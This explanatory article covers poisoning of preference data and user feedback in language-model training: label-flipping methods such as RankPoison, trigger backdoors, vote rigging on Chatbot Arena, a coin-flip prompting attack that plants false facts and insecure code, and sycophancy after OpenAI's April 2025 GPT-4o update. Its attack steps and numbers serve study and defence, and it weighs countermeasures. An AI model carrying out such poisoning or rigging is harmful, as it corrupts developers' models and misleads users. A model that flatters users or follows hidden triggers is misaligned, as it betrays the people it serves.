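Suppose answer A recommends rest for a cold, answer B recommends a herbal remedy, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being preferred. If the labeller honestly picks A, the loss is 0.31 and the gradient with respect to the score gap has size 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, so a step size of 0.1 widens the gap from 1 to 1.027. If an attacker flips the label to B, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient has size 0.73, so the same step size narrows the gap to 0.927. The false label moves the gap almost three times as far because the reward model gave it a lower probability.

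The developer then trains the policy to maximise

average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how much the policy's probabilities have changed, and β sets how much weight that change gets. If false labels have raised the scores of answers like B, the policy will learn to recommend the remedy more often.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. Its loss has the same form, but the gap between the scores becomes

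β × [ln(p(winner) / p₀(winner)) − ln(p(loser) / p₀(loser))]

Here p is the probability that the policy gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it. If training has doubled A's probability and halved B's, the term in brackets is 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the gap is 0.14. A flipped label swaps the winner and the loser, so training makes B more likely relative to A. The developer has no separate reward model to test before the false labels affect the policy.

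### RankPoison: choosing which labels to flip

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model write longer answers by flipping preference labels, without changing any text. Longer answers cost customers more, because companies commonly charge by the token (a word or part of a word). The work dates from 2023 and used models of at most 13 billion parameters, so its figures are out of date, but its method of choosing which labels to flip is still instructive.

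The method, RankPoison, has three steps:

1. Find the comparisons in which the shorter answer won, since flipping these rewards length.
2. Keep those in which an honestly trained reward model gives the two answers similar scores.
3. Flip the ones with the largest difference in length, up to 5 per cent of the dataset.

The second step is meant to hide the attack. Flipping a label changes its loss by the gap between the two scores, which was 1 in the example about colds. When the gap is close to 0, the false label hardly conflicts with what the reward model has learned about safety.

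Wang and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 330,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness, so 5 per cent is up to about 16,500 labels. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the model trained on the original labels on 73.10 per cent of test prompts, compared with 57.09 per cent when the flipped labels were chosen at random from step 1.

| Labels used in training | Average answer length (tokens) | Longer than the honest model's answer | Harmful answers |
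|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| Random flips from step 1 | 74 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 86 | 73.1% | 9.9% |
| RankPoison without step 2 | 116 | 82.4% | 16.7% |

Harmful answers rose by a third under RankPoison, so the researchers' description of it as preserving safety is too generous. Flipping labels at random, though, harmed safety more and lengthened answers less, and a developer would be more likely to notice it.

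As a defence, Wang and colleagues deleted the 5 per cent of training examples with the highest loss and retrained the model. The poisoned model still gave longer answers on 65 per cent of prompts, and harmful answers rose to 12 per cent. The defence probably failed because step 2 picks pairs whose false labels have unremarkable losses. The filter may instead have deleted many genuine labels that were hard to learn.

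In RankPoison, the attacker can search the whole dataset for suitable pairs. A contributor who assembles a dataset could do that, but a paid labeller sees only the pairs in their own queue. When the attacker flipped 1 per cent of the labels instead of 5, RankPoison no longer clearly outperformed random flips.

### Model size, training method and the share of false data

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), another early study, tested two attacks on 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The first rewrote 3 per cent of the preferred answers to mention a brand or a political subject, which requires control of the text as well as the labels. The second swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 5 per cent of the comparisons to make a model less helpful or truthful. Both attacks tied the bad behaviour to a hidden trigger in the prompt. Such triggers can also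 weaken a model's safety training.

Larger models weren't consistently safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the first attack raised the share of answers that mentioned the target by an average of 8 percentage points in the smallest model, 78 points in the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 points in the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Yi-1.5 family, the increase fell from 2.3 to 0.7 points as the model grew. The effect also varied by target. On Llama-3-8b, the same attack added 86 points for "Trump" and 6 for "Tesla".

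Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01 to 5 per cent. The logarithm of how often a model mentioned the target rose roughly linearly with that share. For one Qwen model and "Tesla", their fitted line implies that each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplied the mentions by 4.7. On that line, a share of 0.1 per cent would raise the mentions by only about 17 per cent, from a very low starting point, which doesn't support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model.

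The training method made a modest difference. Under the label-swapping attack, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO dropped an average of 30 points on the quality the attacker targeted. A related method called IPO, which is less prone to overfitting, reduced the drop to 23 points, but the poisoned IPO model behaved less normally when the trigger was absent. A third method, rDPO, assumes that some labels are wrong, but the model trained with it still dropped 28.6 points.

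Good benchmark scores can hide this kind of poisoning. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training in which 10 per cent of the pairs taught the model to express negative views of AI when the subject came up. The models still improved on the benchmark that a developer might use to judge the dataset's value. The models learned to assign higher probability to the attacker's preferred answers, but this carried over only partly to what they wrote in reply to new prompts.

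### Why random mistakes do less harm

Suppose 80 per cent of honest labellers prefer answer A. If 5 per cent of all labels are flipped at random, A still wins 77 per cent of the time. The gap between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21, but A would stay ahead at any random error rate below 50 per cent. An attacker can concentrate the same number of flips on one topic. If comparisons about colds make up 5 per cent of the dataset, the attacker can reverse all of them, and A will then win only 20 per cent of those comparisons.

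This also explains why rDPO helped so little. It replaces the usual loss with

((1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the assumed error rate. In the earlier example, the losses were 0.31 for the honest label and 1.31 for the false one. With ε = 0.05, the formula changes them to 0.26 and 1.37. If 5 per cent of the labels really are wrong at random, the average is again 0.31, as though every label were honest. But if the attacker has flipped every label about colds, the average for that subject is 1.37, and the correction has made matters slightly worse.

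Collecting several labels for each comparison is a more direct defence. With three labellers and a majority vote, an attacker who supplies one label for the pair about colds gets B chosen only 36 per cent of the time, because both honest labellers pick A in the other 64 per cent. If 5 per cent of labellers are dishonest and the company assigns labellers at random, dishonest labellers will hold a majority on only 0.7 per cent of comparisons. The defence is weakest on close comparisons like those RankPoison selects. When honest labellers are evenly split, one attacker among three gets the result they want 75 per cent of the time. The company also has to pay for three times as many labels.

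*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) identifies a lack of defences against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip in a fixed training dataset to produce a particular policy. It proposes versions of DPO for an attacker who can flip only a limited number of labels. This assumption fits the threat better than a random error rate because it allows for flips where they do the most damage. As with the bandit defences, such a guarantee covers only attacks within the assumed limit.

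### Finding the fewest labels to flip

Recent work has made the attacker's choice of which labels to falsify more exact. In the example about colds, the honest label pushed the gap up by 0.27 and the false one pushed it down by 0.73. The difference between the two pushes would be 1 whatever the current scores were. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proved a similar result for DPO with a simplified policy, which describes each answer by a fixed list of features and learns only how much weight to give each one. Flipping a label changes the push on those weights by a fixed amount, β times the difference between the two answers' features.

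An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts, then look for the smallest set of flips whose effects add up to the total push needed for the target policy. If every answer's feature vector has length at most 1, one flip can contribute at most 2β. With β = 0.1, a total push of 3 would need at least 15 flips, and usually more, because the effects rarely all point in the needed direction.

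Finding the smallest set of labels to flip is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues give a slow method for small datasets and a fast one that repeatedly flips the label whose effect best matches the change still needed. On 50 real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found the right seven labels, and the fast one took about a seventh of a millisecond. The policy trained on the altered data was about 19 times as far from the policy trained on the original labels as from the attacker's target.

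However, the test favoured the attacker. The researchers first chose seven labels and then defined the target as the policy that flipping them would produce, so they knew a solution existed. A target chosen for some other reason might be unreachable. The researchers also proved that no attack with a given number of flips can succeed under certain conditions, for example when each flip has a weak effect and the effects point in many different directions. A developer could use these conditions to certify a dataset against a particular target, but only for the simplified policy, because in a full neural network the effect of a flip changes as training proceeds.

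*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method for reducing the number of flipped labels in an existing attack while producing the same reward function. Older experiments such as RankPoison may therefore have flipped more labels than necessary.

Developers could use the same arithmetic to trace harm. If a model has started to recommend the remedy, they can rank the labels by how strongly each one contributed to that change, inspect the top ones and check whether they came from the same few people. This works only after someone has noticed the harm, and the list will include honest labels from people who like the remedy.

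### Rigging the votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, treating each model as a single competitor, and publishes a ranking.

To promote a particular model, an attacker first has to recognise it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) recognised most of the tested models with more than 95 per cent accuracy, using little more than word counts from each answer. They then simulated an attack on about 1.7 million past votes, in which the attacker voted only when the target seemed to be one of the two models being compared.

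| Target's move in the ranking | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker who votes only on the target model has to send many prompts because any one model rarely comes up. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids much of this waste by voting on every pair. If the target is just below model B, a vote for model C over B lowers B's score and helps the target pass it. When the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 false votes raised targets by about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target. Some models rose after only hundreds of votes. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to guess their identities,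 the better version of the attack gained five places on average.

Both studies used copies of the data and did not affect the live ranking. Arena stated in the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking.

### Making false votes expensive

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with Arena on countermeasures and estimated an attack's price as

accounts needed × cost per account + actions × cost per action + cost of the model detector

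Without any protection, the detector cost about $440 and accounted for almost all of the attack's cost. Arena already had bot detection and limits on how fast people could vote, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. A rule against reusing prompts could make the attack far more expensive, because this kind of detector has to be trained on the models' responses to each prompt, at about $2.20 per prompt. At that price, the 18,000 prompts needed to move from fifth to fourth would cost nearly $40,000. The rule does little against an attacker who can recognise the target model's answers to any prompt, as a developer could by hiding a watermark in its own model's answers.

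Arena can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. An attacker who always votes for the target soon stands out if they vote at random on other pairs, but can avoid this by following the public ranking on those pairs. The researchers proposed publishing a slightly altered ranking so that Arena could identify anyone copying it, but larger alterations make the ranking less useful to honest readers.

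Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model that was unlikely to win, based on the existing scores. Even with a strict version of this filter, their attack still gained six or seven places. The filter also discards honest votes that show the ranking is out of date.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to manipulate the ranking with honest votes. The attacker asks only the kinds of question that the target model answers well, then votes for whichever answer is better. In simulations on about 100,000 Arena votes, adding up to 10,000 votes on Croatian prompts lifted one Llama model from 38th place to 23rd. Checks for dishonest votes can't catch this because each vote is sincere. Giving each language equal weight would help, but the attacker could choose a less obvious category, such as prompts that call for creativity.

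Someone who can submit models can also raise the ranking of the model they want to promote by entering copies of another model that it usually beats but its rivals often lose to. This alone moved a model from 19th place to 4th, and combining it with selected prompts raised one model by 45 places. The researchers propose giving more weight to wins by strong models. With this change, adding copies raised a model by at most 8 places instead of 15, though the average gain rose slightly.

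The number of votes needed to raise a model in a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the ranking's total votes. Fleisig and colleagues needed fewer than 2,000 votes to raise many models by two or three places. Arena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so the same change there might take up to 100,000 votes.

Close rankings are fragile even without an attacker. A gap of 50 points on Arena's scale means the higher-ranked model should win only 57 per cent of the time, and many models can be that close together. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests how fragile a ranking is by estimating which votes affect it most, removing them and recalculating it. Arena could use a similar search to decide which votes to investigate, though influential votes are not necessarily false.

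### How a ranking steers developers

False votes on Arena can affect what developers build even if no model trains on them. A high rank brings publicity, customers and investment, so developers have a reason to choose whichever version of a model voters seem to like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena let some companies test multiple versions this way and publish only their best result.

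Choosing among versions of a model is a form of learning from feedback in which the developer makes the update by hand. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each one's score by 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. If someone has cast false votes for versions that flatter users, the developer may build the next model from one of them. The false votes never enter the training data, so removing poisoned labels from that data would not undo their effect.

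Some developers may also train on data from Arena. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. They argue that such gains reflect adaptation to Arena more than general improvement. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete in Arena's ranking, and Arena has disputed parts of their criticism.

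Arena also sells its users' feedback to developers more directly. It offers AI labs detailed analyses of their models based on that feedback, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. False votes could mislead a lab about which weaknesses to fix. None of these studies shows that this has happened, and a lab that also runs its own tests would be harder to mislead.

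## One user's votes on a chatbot's answers

A chatbot's ordinary users seem to have little control over its training data because they can vote only on what it has written. For example, if the chatbot never claims that a certain made-up animal exists, nobody can vote for that claim.

This was one reason to think that training on such votes was fairly safe. Developers also expected the votes of many honest users to outweigh those of a dishonest one. And researchers had described the effects of preference tuning as shallow, changing a model's tone, style and readiness to refuse but not its knowledge. Chen, Guo and colleagues had already warned in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (2024) that learning from users' queries lets users poison a model. Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT and IBM then showed in *LLM Hypnosis* (July 2025) that, in the laboratory, someone who can only write prompts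 and vote can teach a model a false fact.

### Getting the chatbot to write the false answer

The paper's main example is the "wag", a fictional animal from the African jungle. A model with no information about the animal may say that Wag is a dog-walking app. The attacker tells the model to flip an imaginary coin and reply with a sentence about the animal on heads or a sentence about the app on tails. The model writes the false sentence about the animal about half the time, and the attacker votes it up. The attacker can also vote down the sentence about the app when it appears. The company's logs then contain an answer that its own model wrote and a vote that a real user cast.

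Other users won't ask the chatbot to flip a coin about wags, so the attack works only if the training also affects its answer to a plain question. To make this more likely, the attacker can end the prompt with "What is Wag?", a question other users might ask. The researchers call this version Flip + Q.

The attack takes little time. Collecting 200 upvotes requires about 400 prompts, or less than seven hours' work at one prompt a minute.

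### Why even odds give the votes most force

The researchers trained their models with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed for single up or down votes rather than comparisons. It borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In the form that *LLM Hypnosis* uses, the loss for one vote is

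loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z₀))

Here f is 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote, and r is ln(p / p₀), where p and p₀ are again the answer's probabilities under the model being trained and the starting model. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model's answers to the prompt have moved overall. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. As in DPO, β sets how strongly the loss responds to these changes, and here it was 0.1.

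Before training, r and z₀ are both 0, so the loss is 0.5. If training raises the probability of the false sentence from 0.5 to 0.8, r becomes 0.47, z₀ becomes 0.19, and the loss for an upvote falls to 0.493. The drop is small, but training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, and making the false sentence more likely does that.

The effect of a vote depends on how likely the model was to give that answer. If only two answers are possible, the push from an upvote is at first proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the upvoted answer. An answer that the model already gives 99 per cent of the time can hardly become more likely. An upvote on a rare answer has a strong effect, but the attacker must wait for the answer to appear. The table multiplies the strength of an upvote by the chance that the answer appears.

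| Chance of the false answer | Upvotes from 100 prompts | Push per upvote | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| 90% | 90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

Downvoting the true answer doubles every total, so even odds are still best for the attacker. Odds close to even are also easy to get. According to a conference poster for *LLM Hypnosis*, the coin-flip prompt produced the false answer 43 per cent of the time from GPT-5, 47 per cent from Qwen 2.5 and 68 per cent from Zephyr-7B. By the measure in the table, all three rates give the attacker at least 87 per cent of the maximum push. The prompt therefore worked on a commercial model, GPT-5, but the researchers could not train that model on the resulting votes.

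Even odds also defeat a feature of KTO that might have protected the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that an example stops influencing training when r − z₀ is very high or very low, and suggested that this helps KTO ignore mislabelled answers. But an answer that starts at 50 per cent can at most double in probability, so r can't exceed 0.69. With β = 0.1, that is far too small for KTO to discount the upvote.

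### What the false votes changed

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model from 2023. In the wag experiment, the researchers trained it on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, and represented the votes of honest users. The researchers then compared the probabilities the model assigned to a false statement and a true one. For some targets, they also asked the model open-ended questions and read its answers.

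| False content | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wag, coin flip only | Two statements | 5% | 51% |
| Wag, Flip + Q | Two statements | 5% | 65% |
| Financial news | Two statements | 34% | 86.7% |
| Wag, with 5,000 poisoned examples of 10,000 | Open-ended | – | 16% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | – | 60% |

The researchers also tried an attacker who could write the answers as well as vote on them. The model trained on this attacker's feedback chose the false statement about the wag 97 per cent of the time. Restricting users to voting on the model's own answers weakened the attack, but it was still two thirds as successful. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at about 60 per cent, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

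The financial news consisted of four invented headlines, including one about a 9 per cent one-day fall in the US stock market. The model preferred the false headlines 34 per cent of the time even without false votes, which the researchers attribute to small models' tendency to make things up.

The insecure code switches off a program's check that it has connected to the genuine server, so someone intercepting the connection could read or alter the data. This result is the most worrying because the model wrote the flaw into code that a user might run without noticing it. The pattern probably spread more easily than the wag because it is common in real programs, so the votes only had to make the model choose a familiar option more often, whereas the wag was new to it. The attack also used a larger share of false votes, with 2,000 of the 5,000 examples poisoned in the experiment described in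 the paper's first version.

### Recognising a claim and volunteering it

The tests with two statements exaggerate how often a chatbot's users would see false statements. Suppose a model would answer a question about wags with the false sentence 0.2 per cent of the time and with a particular true sentence 0.1 per cent of the time. The test counts this as a success for the attacker, although 998 users in 1,000 would not see the false sentence. The published settings also list the same file of invented facts for training and testing, so the model may sometimes have been choosing wording from its training data.

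Open-ended answers are the better guide, and the fictional facts appeared in few of them. The animal appeared in only 16 per cent of answers even when half of a 10,000-example training set was poisoned. The *LLM Hypnosis* poster reports 11 per cent for the wag and 8 per cent for the financial news, both with a large amount of training data. These rates would matter for a chatbot with millions of users, but they are far below 65 and 86.7 per cent.

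The effects were also much smaller when the model was trained with DPO rather than KTO, although the conference abstract for *LLM Hypnosis* describes them as persisting under both. To use DPO, a developer would first have to turn single votes into comparisons. The coin-flip prompt supplies these, because the attacker can vote up one answer to it and vote down the other.

The experiments simulated honest votes with data from UltraFeedback, which may have favoured the attacker. Zephyr's developers had already trained the model on that dataset, so more of the same data changed it little and did little to counteract the false votes. The experiments also covered only a few invented facts and headlines and one kind of insecure code.

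In a real system, false votes can be a much smaller share of the training data. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta chatbot's answers users would give a "Love" reaction, a heart. Only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages received one. The training set had a million examples, and the researchers raised the share with a heart to 10 per cent so that the model had enough to learn from. Two hundred false hearts would be 0.02 per cent of that dataset, compared with the 10 per cent in the wag experiment. But they would be 0.2 per cent of the hearts, and a far larger share of the hearts on any obscure subject.

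Meta's method might block false claims about the wag in another way. KTO trains the model on the answer the attacker voted for. Meta instead had the chatbot write four new answers to a prompt, scored them and trained it on the best. If the prompt is a plain question and none of the four answers mentions the animal, the reward model has no false claim to reward. However, Meta took these prompts from real conversations, so an attacker's coin-flip prompts could be among them. Nobody has published a test of the attack on such a system.

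No one has shown that the attack works on a commercial chatbot. The researchers contacted major providers and acknowledged that unpublished filters may already stop it. But companies do train on users' votes, as OpenAI did for its withdrawn GPT-4o update.

### Do honest votes dilute false ones?

An attacker's influence seems to depend more on the number of false votes than on their share of the total. The program in *LLM Hypnosis* went through the data once, in batches of 33 examples. With 200 false votes among 2,000 examples, it would make 61 updates, each including about three false votes. If the company added 18,000 honest votes, the share of false votes would fall from 10 to 1 per cent. The program would then make 606 updates, and only about one in three would include a false vote. But it would still use each false vote once, with a weight of one thirty-third of an update, so the total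 push towards the wag would be about the same.

Honest votes offset the effect of the false ones only if they favor the opposite behavior, and votes on recipes or holiday plans mostly don't. A company can weaken the false votes' effect by limiting how much data it uses. If it picked 2,000 of the 20,000 examples at random, it would train on only about 20 of the false votes.

The experiments with financial news fit this account fairly well. The researchers tried up to 1,000 false votes and up to 10,000 ordinary ones, with 240 training runs for each combination. Adding 1,000 false votes raised the rate at which the model chose false headlines from 27 to 85 per cent with 2,000 ordinary examples, and from 32 to 73 per cent with 10,000. Five times as much ordinary data therefore cut the increase from 58 percentage points to 41, a much smaller reduction than the change in proportions would suggest.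 The revised paper reports the 73 per cent result at a ratio of 1 to 100, but the first version reports it for 1,000 false votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, or 1 to 10. If the revised ratio is right, about 100 false votes among 10,000 were enough to produce that result.

Larger experiments with another kind of poisoning support the same conclusion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents that taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred such documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training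 text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, when developers adapt a trained model. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. But Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker writes the poisoned text. A rare trigger also makes the attack easier because ordinary data almost never contradicts it, whereas ordinary data can contradict a false answer to a common question. The researchers also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a similar backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with the trigger.

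Honest votes counter false ones best when they concern the same question. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when people disagree about two possible answers to a prompt, a KTO update with default settings makes the majority's answer more likely relative to the other. If 300 honest users asked what the US central bank had done and voted for the true answer, they might outweigh 200 false votes. The proof doesn't quite cover this case, because the attacker votes on responses to a coin-flip prompt, while the honest users vote on responses to a plain question. Honest users also may never vote against a false claim about something as obscure as wags.

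### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even help an attacker. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model's output can carry traces of its behaviour that another copy of the same model learns in training. A fresh copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

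In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to link German with the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the German habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

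share of the habit learned = 1 / (1 + c / n + c / (a + q × m))

Here n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the habit with the task, and c represents its resistance to linking the habit with the name. The researchers use illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, the model learns 3 per cent of the habit if there is no clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76 per cent, but adding the same number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3 per cent.

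The experiments broadly agree with the formula. When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In another experiment, they trained a model on examples of reward hacking under a prompt that asked for it. Misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent when they added the model's own clean answers from similar tasks. When they used four unrelated datasets instead, the rate was between 6.0 and 9.7 per cent.

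In the wag attack, the coin-flip instruction has the same role as the name Michael. Honest votes on plain questions about wags should therefore teach the model to link the false claim to coin flips, which would keep it away from ordinary users. The *LLM Hypnosis* poster suggests instead that ordinary feedback helps the poisoned behaviour spread to new contexts, but the work on clean data gives little support to this. In one of its experiments, training on harmful examples alone spread a harmful habit everywhere. Adding a trigger and general instructions confined the habit to prompts with the trigger.

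Honest votes could be more useful to an attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour. For example, an attacker who wants the chatbot to answer falsely only when a prompt mentions a certain company could vote honestly on similar questions about other companies, and the contrast could help the model learn the trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained on whole answers rather than votes, so this remains a guess. Their work does show that a developer can't establish that a suspicious user's data is safe by training a test model on it alone, because the harm may appear only when it is mixed with other data.

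The proportion of poisoned data still matters in some cases. In the German experiment, when there were very few poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch held less than one of them. The same paper cites earlier work on preference data in which poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the data failed to create a backdoor that worked regardless of the prompt. A developer should therefore estimate both the number of false votes and the number of honest votes on the same subject.

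### Filtering answers that the prompt dictated

*LLM Hypnosis* tests no defences, but a filter could detect the attack because the attacker has to put the false claim into the prompt. The model wouldn't make the claim otherwise. The simplest filter would discard a vote if the answer mostly repeats a sentence from the prompt. It would catch the coin-flip prompt about wags, which contains the whole answer.

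A text comparison would also discard many honest votes, because people who ask a chatbot to correct an essay or shorten an email expect the answer to repeat much of the prompt. The developer could get feedback on such tasks from paid labellers instead. The comparison would be less useful against the insecure code, because that prompt mentions only one setting and the model writes the rest of the program.

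A better filter would measure how much the answer depends on the instructions. The developer could calculate the answer's probability twice, once with the full prompt and once with only the question. If the sentence about the wag has a probability of 0.5 after the coin-flip prompt and one in a million after "What is Wag?", the instructions made it 500,000 times as likely. This test should also catch the insecure setting if the model rarely chooses it unprompted. But a high ratio doesn't prove an attack, because a user who pastes in a company's holiday policy and asks about it will also get an answer the model couldn't have given otherwise. The developer would also need a reliable way to separate the question from the instructions.

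The developer must discard the whole example, not just the suspicious part of the prompt. Deleting the coin-flip instruction but keeping the vote would leave the question "What is Wag?", the false answer and a thumbs up. Examples of that kind produced the 97 per cent result, so deleting only the instruction would help the attacker.

Filters for harmful content are poorly suited to this problem, since a sentence about a jungle animal is harmless in itself. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to remove reactions that discouraged their chatbot from refusing improper requests, but it helped only marginally. They kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety reward to balance them. Such a reward can restrain a chatbot that complies too readily with dangerous requests, but it doesn't penalize it for saying that wags exist.

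Checking the prompt would be worthwhile even without attackers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user got around a chatbot's safety training and then praised the answer. The user may not have meant to influence anyone else's chatbot, but training on the praise would still reward the harmful answer.

Limits on each user's influence, like those for spam reports, would also help against this attack. Two hundred votes from one account on one obscure subject are easy to notice, and if each account were limited to ten votes per subject, the attacker would need 20 accounts. The developer could also group similar prompts from different accounts and count each group as a single vote. An attacker can vary the wording, but the false claim has to stay recognisable for the votes to add up.

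Some false votes will get through, so the developer should also check what the new model has learned. A fixed test set is unlikely to include a question about wags. The developer could instead list the subjects that received unusually many votes, ask the old and new models plain questions about them, and look for claims that appear only in the new model's answers. If the false claim appears in 11 per cent of answers, asking once will probably miss it, but asking 20 times has about a 90 per cent chance of revealing it.

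## Drift without an attacker: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and a controlled experiment

A chatbot can get worse even if all the user feedback it learns from is sincere. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The company withdrew the update within days and partly blamed its use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It did not suggest that any of the ratings were dishonest. In experiments with simulated users, the same kind of training has produced far more harmful behaviour.

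### Five days in April

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its chatbot. Developers test many small training changes separately, combine the promising ones into a single model and evaluate the result. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, for example on whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

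The April update combined several changes, including some to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users.

The new model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that users in the test preferred the new version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

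OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them felt that HH was slightly off. OpenAI says these staff were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in the new version. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the staff had only their impressions to weigh against good numbers, and the company relied on the numbers.

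OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

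### How one more reward can change the winner

OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has not published the weights or scores, but an invented example can illustrate the problem.

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer lists the risks, and a flattering one praises the user's instincts. The primary reward scores them 0.8 and 0.6. Half of users would give the candid answer a thumbs up, and 90 per cent would give one to the flattering answer. The developer combines the two signals as

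reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × chance of a thumbs up

where w is the weight of the votes.

| Weight of the votes | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher whenever w is above one third, although the users and the answers are the same in every row. Even a lead of 0.04 can do harm, because training keeps making the higher-scoring answer more likely.

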